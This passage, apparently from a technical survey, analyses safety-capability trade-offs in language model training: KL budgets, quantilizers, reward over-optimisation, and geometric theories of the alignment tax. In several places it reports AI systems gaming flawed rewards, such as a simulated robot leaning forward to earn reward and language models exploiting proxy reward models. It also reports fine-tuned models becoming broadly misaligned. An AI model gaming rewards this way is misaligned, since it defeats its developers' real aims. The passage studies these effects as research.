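A developer who wants more safety moves up this table. Tightening the limit from 8 to 2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) loses 2 units of reward, or 0.33 per nat. Tightening from 2 to 0.5 loses 0.67 per nat, and going from 0.5 to zero loses 2 per nat. The slope grows without bound as K approaches zero. Each nat of tightening loses more reward than the one before, so this frontier has diminishing returns to safety.

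No training method can beat this curve. Mroueh proved that the gain is at most σ√(2K) for any model, provided the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. The proof rests on a standard inequality: for any t > 0,

G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A better algorithm can't raise this upper bound, which is higher only if the reference model already produces exceptionally good responses more often, because somewhat fatter tails add a term proportional to K.

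Best-of-n sampling is a crude method, but it gets close to the ceiling. The developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 3.44 at 5.9 nats.

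### Quantilizers

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare response has changed a lot. Suppose the reference model gives a disastrous response one time in a billion, and the trained model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves the same. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats, although the disastrous response has become ten million times more likely.

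A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The developer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random. A stock-trading quantilizer might choose among the best 1% of what human traders would do. If human traders almost never crash the market, the quantilizer will rarely do so.

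The guarantee follows from one observation. An action with probability p(a) in the trusted distribution has a probability of at most p(a)/q under the quantilizer. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a),

where P is the quantilizer's distribution. Expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the baseline, even for harms that nobody has thought of. Quantilizing is also the best strategy with this guarantee. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the most useful plan is to raise the best actions to that cap and drop the rest.

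The rewards in the table follow a standard normal distribution. The last column subtracts the most hidden harm the quantilizer could do if actions from the trusted distribution do hidden harm worth 0.01 units of reward on average.

| q | Mean reward | Divergence, log(1/q) | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed reward after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 10 × baseline | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.6 | 100 × baseline | 1.67 |
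| 0.001 | 3.37 | 6.9 | 1,000 × baseline | −6.63 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.91 to the mean reward, and lowering it again to 0.001 adds only 0.70, while the limit on harm grows tenfold each time. The guarantee barely changes in the first step but breaks down in the second. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

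The quantilizer caps how much more likely any one response can become, which lowers its reward. At a divergence of 4.6 nats, its mean reward is 2.67, while the exponential reweighting in π* would reach 3.03. But π* has no such cap, so it has no comparable guarantee about harm.

Long sequences of decisions weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-action sequence can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the trusted distribution. The system keeps the original bound only if it ranks whole sequences, which is much harder computationally. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly, along with settings where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

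In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simulated games, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. Each game gave the agent a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel but earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than the agents that maximised the flawed reward.

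Plain imitation of the demonstrations was a harder baseline. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem. Carey also proved that the guarantee depends on the reward never falling more than a fixed amount below an action's true value. If the reward can fall below it without limit, a quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee.

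### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

The square-root law describes the reward that the developer trains on, which in RLHF is only a proxy for what people want. Training can raise the proxy while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

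The gold score first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With d = √K, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted and differ between methods and proxies. The a term alone gives the square-root law, and the b term bends the curve down. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^{a/b − 1} for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

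Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. The gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, although the larger model improved less.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. In that setting, a developer could trace the curve of gold score against divergence with checkpoints from one unpenalised run, without a sweep over β. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

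The same paper also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, yet reached a higher peak. A model can change in ways that affect neither reward, such as rewording its answers, and those changes still increase the divergence.

Two kinds of error in the proxy explain the shape. Random noise makes the developer select partly for luck, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. In the simplest models of noise, noise alone never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

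Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use other simple loss functions. They fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. The utility score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

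With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference. When penalties were weak, most models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in K. A quadratic curve in √K fitted about as well as that formula, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

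Since these methods have no separate proxy to exploit, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the cause in the loss function, which compares only the responses in the dataset and leaves the rest unconstrained. Their smallest example has three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one marking response 1 as better than response 2 and the other marking it as worse. A model can minimise the loss by splitting its probability evenly between those two, but also by giving nearly all its probability to response 3, which appears nowhere in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences outside the data.

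### Why tightening past the peak improves both scores

Beyond the peak, a model closer to the reference also has a higher true reward. The table illustrates this with invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2, in the best-of-n formula. It uses √K as the proxy gain because proxy scores in the experiments grew roughly in line with √K.

| Divergence K | Proxy gain | True gain | Slope of true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
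| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.075 |

The model at K = 16 has the same true gain as the one at K = 1, with sixteen times the divergence. Every model beyond K = 6.25 is dominated, so the frontier ends there. Tightening the limit from 16 to 6.25 lowers the divergence and raises the true gain. Below 6.25, tightening it further reduces the true gain, but only slightly at first, by 0.05 from 6.25 to 4.

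A developer who plots only the proxy reward will miss the peak in true reward. The proxy increases with each row of the table, so tightening the limit from 16 to 6.25 appears to lose 1.5 units of reward when it actually gains 0.45. The apparent trade-off between safety and utility in that range comes from an error in the utility score. To find the peak, the developer needs to measure true reward separately, for example with new human comparisons.

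Mroueh derived a ceiling of similar shape on the true gain. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by at least δ times the divergence, the ceiling is roughly σ√(2K) − δK. (Strictly, the K in the second term is the divergence of the model that would be best for the true reward.) The first term dominates when K is small and the second when K is large, so the ceiling rises and then falls as K grows.

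Retraining the proxy can move the peak in true reward. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who collects fresh comparisons and trains a new proxy at k evenly spaced stages. If a and b stay the same at each stage and the distances √K add up, the final true reward rises by b d log k. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because each stage then covers a very short distance, where the formula breaks down.

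### How the budget should grow with data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so more divergence helps only while K is below log M, and more data helps only once K is above it.

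Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The trained model sees the comparisons and then picks a relevant response. They proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the square-root law again. For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the others, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the model picks the top response among those 2pM, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Noisy labels only make that response harder to find, so the same bound holds.

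Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can come close to the ceiling by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. These comparisons rank all the chosen responses, so the model can pick the best relevant one.

To test the law, they repeated Gao's design with newer models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They also tried exponential reweighting, the π* formula above, on the same sampled responses.

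With noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M fitted the peak with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, and 0.989 and 0.972 for the larger ones. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √M and M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. Log M fitted nearly as well as √log M, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but statistical tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

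In practice, K should grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, the same increase as when n grows tenfold in best-of-n sampling. So a developer with ten times the data can choose from about ten times as many responses. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives how fast K should grow but not its starting value. A developer would have to find the peak at one data size and extrapolate.

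Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, so the returns to data are slow. The evidence does not cover ordinary RLHF, because Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model rather than training a new one. Their gold rewards were not exactly normal, but the law still fit.

### Closeness is not safety

A model can stay very close to its reference and still exploit the reward badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some models then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, yet are no better than the reference on the true reward.

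Suppose the probability that the proxy exceeds x is 1/x². Scores above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A model that produces such a score once in 100,000 responses raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, and its divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Under the square-root law with σ = 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50 nats. Since the model is otherwise unchanged, its true reward hardly changes.

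Current reward models do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models scored unusually highly. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Future sources of reward may have heavy tails, but a developer can rule out the resulting failure by capping the reward.

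Another theorem in the same paper shows that, with light tails and errors independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. In the experiments, the true reward rises and then falls, so real errors don't meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

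A more basic objection is that the reference model may be unsafe. If it complies with 1% of harmful requests, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could comply with 10%, and one with q = 0.01 could comply with all of them. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour, an obvious candidate, includes writing malicious code and dangerous advice, and a model pretrained on the internet has learned from both.

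A limit on divergence can block safety training. Suppose the reference model refuses 1% of harmful requests and the developer wants a new model that refuses 99%. On those requests, the new model must diverge from the reference by at least 4.5 nats, so a tight limit rules it out. A plot that uses closeness to the reference as its measure of safety would also rank the new model as less safe than the reference.

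Mroueh assigns the axes the other way round, with reward representing safety and closeness to the original model representing usefulness. The square-root law still applies, so a safety gain of G requires a divergence of at least G²/(2σ²), and doubling the gain quadruples this minimum. How much usefulness the model loses depends on whether the changes that make it safer also impair its other abilities.

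## How overlap between safety and capability sets the shape

Safety training reduces usefulness when it changes something the model also needs for other work. According to one of the two main theories, this happens when the same prompt has one answer in the safety examples and another in the task examples. According to the other, it happens when safety and a skill rely on related patterns of activity inside the model.

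### Overlap in the training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a developer who fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task, such as editing code. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the developer uses substitute ("proxy") safety data and solves

minimise L_task(θ) subject to L_proxy(θ) ≤ ε₁.

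Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Each L is a loss, the average of −log P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the dataset's answer y after prompt x. Chen and colleagues analyse the penalised version,

minimise L_task(θ) + λ L_proxy(θ).

Two gaps measure the result, and smaller is better for both. The safety gap G_s is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss possible on that data. The capability gap G_f is the same difference for the task data.

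Their theorem on safety has the form

G_s ≤ C/λ + mismatch,

where C is a constant and the mismatch grows with the differences between the original and proxy data, in both prompts and answers. A stronger penalty therefore shrinks the bound like 1/λ, down to a floor that only better proxy data can lower. To get the 1/λ term, Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with one that copies the proxy answers perfectly. The trained model has the lowest total loss, so λ times its extra proxy loss can't exceed what it saves on the task. They assume that losses are bounded, which caps that saving at C.

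Their theorem on capability is

G_f ≤ λ Σ D(x) KL(μ_proxy(x)‖μ_task(x)).

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is the frequency of x in the proxy data, and the KL divergence measures how much the two datasets' answers to x differ. The bound is proportional to λ and to the amount of conflicting overlap, so it is zero when the datasets share no prompts.

This proof uses a hypothetical patchwork model that gives the task answers on every task prompt and the proxy answers on all other prompts. The model is perfect at the task and loses safety only on shared prompts. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may be unable to behave this way. Chen and colleagues assume that the network can match each dataset's answers separately, while the proof requires one set of parameters to match both at once.

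In practice, training on one kind of prompt affects others. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, also lowered its loss on harmful tasks, so the model became more likely to give harmful answers as it learned to be useful. A developer therefore can't rule out a trade-off just by checking that no prompt appears in both datasets.

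Chen and colleagues also study a developer who has no safety data at all and keeps the parameters close to those of the aligned model, θ_s:

minimise L_task(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ_s‖ ≤ ε₂.

The safety gap then satisfies

G_s ≤ G_s(θ_s) + kε₂,

where k is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change near θ_s. For capability, they give

G_f ≤ G_f(θ_s) − ‖g‖²/(2h),

where g is the gradient of the task loss at θ_s and h limits how quickly that gradient changes. The proof takes one step of length ‖g‖/h down the gradient, so it works only if ε₂ is at least that large. With a tighter limit, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only ε₂‖g‖ − hε₂²/2.

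If ‖g‖ and h are both 1, the guaranteed capability improvement is 0.5 at ε₂ = 1, 0.375 at ε₂ = 0.5 and zero at ε₂ = 0. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.5 reduces the guaranteed improvement by 0.125, and tightening it from 0.5 to 0 reduces it by 0.375. The safety bound improves by the same amount both times, so these guarantees show diminishing returns to safety.

### Upper bounds are not the frontier

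Plotting the safety bound against the capability bound would give a smooth curve where halving the removable part of the safety gap doubles the capability gap. The real frontier may have a different shape, because the upper bounds only limit how large the gaps can be.

A small invented case has an exact answer. Suppose both datasets contain a single prompt, and the proxy data are the original safety data. The task data comply with the request 90% of the time and the safety data 10%. The model with the lowest penalised loss complies with probability (0.9 + 0.1λ)/(1 + λ), which gives these gaps:

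| λ | Safety gap | Capability gap | Bound on capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 17.6 |

At λ = 10, the bound is about 14 times the actual capability gap. The bound keeps rising with λ, but the actual gap never exceeds 1.76, the gap of a model that copies the safety data. For large λ, the safety gap falls as 1/λ², faster than the theorem guarantees.

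The exact curve still has diminishing returns. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the safety gap by 0.91 and adds 0.35 to the capability gap. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the safety gap by only 0.35 and adds 0.91 to the capability gap. If the datasets shared no prompts and the patchwork model were achievable, both gaps would be zero at every positive λ, so the frontier would be a single point, although the safety bound would still be C/λ.

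### What the Llama-2 sweep found

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They treated Orca as the safety data, so their safety score was the loss on general instructions. They did not test whether the model refused harmful requests.

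The proxy results support the idea that mismatch sets a floor. Orca was the best proxy for Orca, followed by Alpaca-GPT-4, which beat Alpaca at every positive λ. Alpaca-GPT-4 and Alpaca have identical prompts, so the difference between them must come from the answers, which GPT-4 wrote for Alpaca-GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model wrote for Alpaca.

With Orca as the proxy, a smaller capability gap came with a larger safety gap across the sweep. The trade-off was weakest when Orca was paired with Commitpackft, a set of code edits. The capability loss was larger with Alpaca, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the similarity between its instructions and Orca's. That is plausible, but much of an edited file also repeats the original, so losses on code edits, and the gaps between them, may be smaller to begin with.

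All five values of λ gave the task more weight than safety, so the sweep provides little evidence about strong penalties. In a separate comparison, staying close to the aligned model's parameters limited the safety gap but left a larger capability gap than training on safety data did.

### Overlap inside the model

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a frontier from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text. The theory assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists. Moving a representation along a safety direction v makes the model safer, and moving it along a capability direction c makes it better at some task. Both directions have length 1, and α is the angle between them.

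Safety training shifts the representation by δ, whose length can be at most B. This limit is a simplified version of a KL divergence budget. The changes in safety and capability are

ΔS = v·δ and ΔC = c·δ.

To find the frontier, split δ into a part along c and a part at right angles to it. The part along c must have length ΔC, which leaves at most √(B² − ΔC²) for the rest. The safety direction has a component of cos α along c and sin α at right angles to it, so the greatest possible safety gain is

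ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

This curve is part of an ellipse. With B = 1 and α = 120°, giving up capability has these effects:

| Capability change | Safety gain | Capability lost per unit of further safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.964 | 3.6 |
| −0.5 | 1 | no further gain possible |

Giving up the first 0.25 units of capability raises safety by 0.098, but giving up the next 0.25 raises it by only 0.036. Once the loss exceeds 0.5, giving up more capability also reduces safety, so models in that range are dominated.

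Even at 120°, both scores can rise by 0.5 from the starting model. The starting model lies inside the frontier, since Young's theory assumes that the same budget could have gone towards capability. The trade-off is over how to divide a limited amount of change between safety and capability.

### The missing sign

Young defines the alignment tax rate for one capability as τ = cos²α. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space spanned by their directions. The rate gives the safety gain available with capability held fixed, which is B√(1 − τ). Squaring removes the sign, however, and without the sign the rate can't tell a developer whether maximum safety raises or lowers capability:

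| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain at fixed capability | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, but the safest model is more capable than the starting model at 60° and less capable at 120°.

The problem is worst at α = 0, which Young calls the "entangled regime" and describes as one where safety gains reduce capability by nearly the same amount. But the formula gives ΔS = ΔC there, so both scores rise together and there is no trade-off. A developer just can't raise safety while holding capability fixed. The one-to-one loss occurs at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Elsewhere in the paper, Young proves that capability gains can add to safety when the directions agree, and calls this a negative tax. Reporting cos α with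 its sign would distinguish 0° from 180°.

### Can anyone measure the angle?

Young's most practical proposal is to measure the angles before safety training and use them to predict which capabilities will suffer. In Young's theory, each capability has its own tax rate, so some should suffer more than others. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that after preference training, one 4-billion-parameter model stayed within five points of its earlier score at extracting information, but became slightly worse at producing structured data and much worse at a routing task. These results fit Young's theory, but they would also fit many others, because nobody used the angles to predict the losses.

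It is also unclear whether safety has a direction of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for one in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed each model's weights. Then they fine-tuned the models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the new update that lay along those directions. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced harmfulness about as fast but reduced mathematics accuracy faster. The supposed safety directions seemed to matter for learning in general.

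Other experiments found partial separation. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), researchers added a vector to a Qwen model's representations to change how sycophantic it was. This also made attacks succeed 10.6 percentage points more often. Removing a component averaged from three other behaviours cut that increase to 4.7 points and preserved the intended effect. Safety may also need more than one direction, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found for some kinds of refusal.

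These results are hard to reconcile with either extreme of Young's theory. Ponkshe and colleagues could not remove harmfulness selectively, as they should have been able to if safety were fully independent of capability. If safety and capability were inseparable, the steering correction should have destroyed the intended effect, but it did not.

### Which overlap shrinks in larger models

Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

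τ = τ₀ + R(d),

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. R(d) comes from crowding. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles to one another. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. With m unrelated capabilities, crowding therefore adds about m/d to the tax rate.

Suppose τ₀ is 0.25 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. In 1,000 dimensions, the tax rate is about 0.35 and the safety gain at fixed capability is about 0.81B. In 10,000 dimensions, the rate falls to about 0.26 and the gain rises to about 0.86B. Adding more dimensions can't raise the gain above about 0.87B. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, neither τ₀ nor the crowding part of the tax rate shrinks.

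The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation. Chemistry knowledge may likewise overlap with the ability to make dangerous compounds. A larger model would still have both overlaps. But τ₀ is also a sum of squares, so its value is the same whether the overlap helps or hurts. The overlap could be a lasting benefit if, for example, understanding a request better helped a model both to answer it and to recognise harm.

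Young proposes measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models of different sizes. A rate that keeps falling as the models get larger would suggest crowding, and one that levels off, a lasting overlap. Askell and colleagues found a loosely similar contrast, in which the tax vanished in larger models for programming but not for Lambada, though they measured test scores rather than angles.

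The 1/d rate depends on unrelated concepts having random directions. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations, so the exact rate may be wrong even if some taxes shrink with model size and others don't.

### Trade-offs between two safety goals

A developer may have several safety goals that conflict with one another, such as avoiding harm and being honest. Young shows that the same ellipse describes the trade-off between two goals when capability stays fixed. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their directions, and let a and b be the components of the two directions along the capability direction. With capability fixed, the angle θ between what remains of the two goals satisfies

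cos θ = (ρ − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b have opposite signs, −ab is positive, and holding the capability fixed makes the goals better aligned. Young concludes that this can improve the trade-off. For example, if better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, fixing the level of reasoning removes one source of conflict.

The improvement depends on how one measures the gains. When B = 1, ρ = 0, a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, both goals can improve by 0.707 at once without the capability constraint. With the constraint, cos θ is 0.56 and the largest equal gain rises to 0.884, but only because Young divides each gain by the most that the constraint still allows, which is 0.8. In the original units, the equal gain is still 0.884 × 0.8 = 0.707. The constraint also lowers the best possible gain on either goal alone from 1 to 0.8.

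A constraint only removes options, so it cannot push the frontier outward in the original units. Young's result is still useful for finding constraints that do little damage. If a and b were both 0.6, the same constraint would cut the equal gain from 0.707 to 0.374.

Young's results describe small changes to a model, averaged over ordinary inputs. Large changes could rotate the safety and capability directions, and attackers look for unusual inputs that averaging can hide. The theory assumes the safety direction is known, so a developer who measured the wrong property would get an accurate frontier for that property rather than for safety. Young ran no new experiments and describes the match with earlier findings as retrospective.

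### When losses start at zero

Young's formula also assumes that a small shift can raise capability. If the model is at a peak for some skill, small shifts in any direction leave that skill almost unchanged, and the loss grows with the square of the shift. This changes the shape of the frontier, because the first gains in safety then barely reduce the skill.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, reach a similar conclusion for steering, which adds a vector to a model's representations while it runs. They prove bounds under which safety rises roughly in line with the vector's strength r at first, while helpfulness falls with r². They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer. If safety rises by pr and helpfulness falls by qr², then

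helpfulness lost = (q/p²) × (safety gained)².

Doubling the safety gain quadruples the loss of helpfulness, and the loss per unit of added safety starts at zero. This result assumes that the vector acts like random noise on unrelated questions, favouring right answers as often as wrong ones. A systematic overlap of the kind Young describes would break that assumption. Wolf and colleagues observed both patterns in experiments that measured helpfulness with programming tasks and questions from several fields.

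The same mathematics applies when a developer starts with a safe model and trains it for a task. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure safety by the probability that a model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the starting model already matches those responses perfectly. The loss of safety from a small parameter change δ is then a KL divergence. It is smallest at δ = 0, so its first-order term vanishes, leaving

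safety loss ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter change affects the model's answers to safety prompts. If F is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 0.1 loses 0.5 nats in the first direction and 0.005 in the second.

This formula implies a frontier. Suppose the task gain is approximately g·δ, where g is the direction of fastest improvement, and the developer will accept a safety loss of at most ε. The best possible gain is

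√(2ε gᵀF⁻¹g).

With ε = 0.02 and g of length 1, the gain is 0.02 if g points in the sensitive direction above and 0.2 if it points in the other direction. Quadrupling the permitted safety loss doubles the task gain, as in the square-root law for KL budgets. The overlap between the task and the sensitive directions determines the curve's height but not its square-root shape.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the same quadratic formula and derives a closed-form expression for the task performance lost by staying within a safety limit. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, predicted safety losses matched actual losses with an R² of 0.991. This is strong support for the formula as a measure of damage, although damage is easier to predict from a known update than before training.

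### How harmless training can drift into unsafe directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe, even though a random update to billions of parameters should almost never do much damage if only a few directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues explain this with the curvature of the task loss. Training may start at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the gradient changes as the model moves and can bend the path towards them. The drift into those directions grows like t², where t is training time. The safety loss scales with the square of the drift, so it grows like t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

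The proof does not fully establish the fourth-power law. Its bound on the safety loss allows an error that grows with the cube of the total parameter change, and so as t³ early in training. For small t, that error can exceed the t⁴ term. The experiments don't establish the law either, because they tested whether overlap predicts damage, not how fast damage grows.

In those experiments, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on seven datasets. They used an approximate Fisher matrix to compute an overlap score for each update, and had another model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. When they trained all of Llama's weights, harmfulness rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 mathematics problems and to 3.65 after bad medical advice. The overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It did not flag one set of ordinary instructions,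 which raised harmfulness to 3.70 and had been chosen because its gradients resembled those of harmful data.

The score also worked poorly with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Llama's harmfulness was 1.10 after LoRA training on the mathematics problems, about the same as before, although Springer and colleagues conclude that safety loss is unavoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings often cause the damage. They reduced unsafe responses from an initial 16% by changing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. Some of the safety that models lose in fine-tuning is therefore due to badly tuned runs that end below the frontier.

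## Experiments that vary the strength of a safety term

Most of the theories so far predict diminishing returns to safety, and researchers can test this by varying the strength of a safety term across training runs of real language models. The published sweeps are small, with as few as three settings, and all of those below used models with at most 9 billion parameters. In most of them the trade-off curve bends, though for different reasons, and in one it is almost straight.

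### A KL penalty on alignment data

Several sweeps concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious answers to general questions.

In July 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of preventing this with a small set of alignment data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data to protect its other behaviour. The test was to produce a model that gives bad medical advice and behaves well everywhere else, which is demanding because the task conflicts directly with safety. The utility score was the share of medical answers that a judge model rated as misaligned. The safety score was the share of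 answers to broad questions that it rated as aligned.

Mixing the alignment data into the training data did not help, and even lowered general alignment slightly. Giving those samples more weight did raise general alignment, but it lowered task performance. Two methods gave the best trade-offs. One was DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and the other was a KL penalty on the alignment data:

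minimise L_task(θ) + β × (average KL divergence from the reference model on the alignment data).

The reference model is Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning. The penalty covers only the alignment data, so it lets the model's medical answers change while discouraging changes elsewhere.

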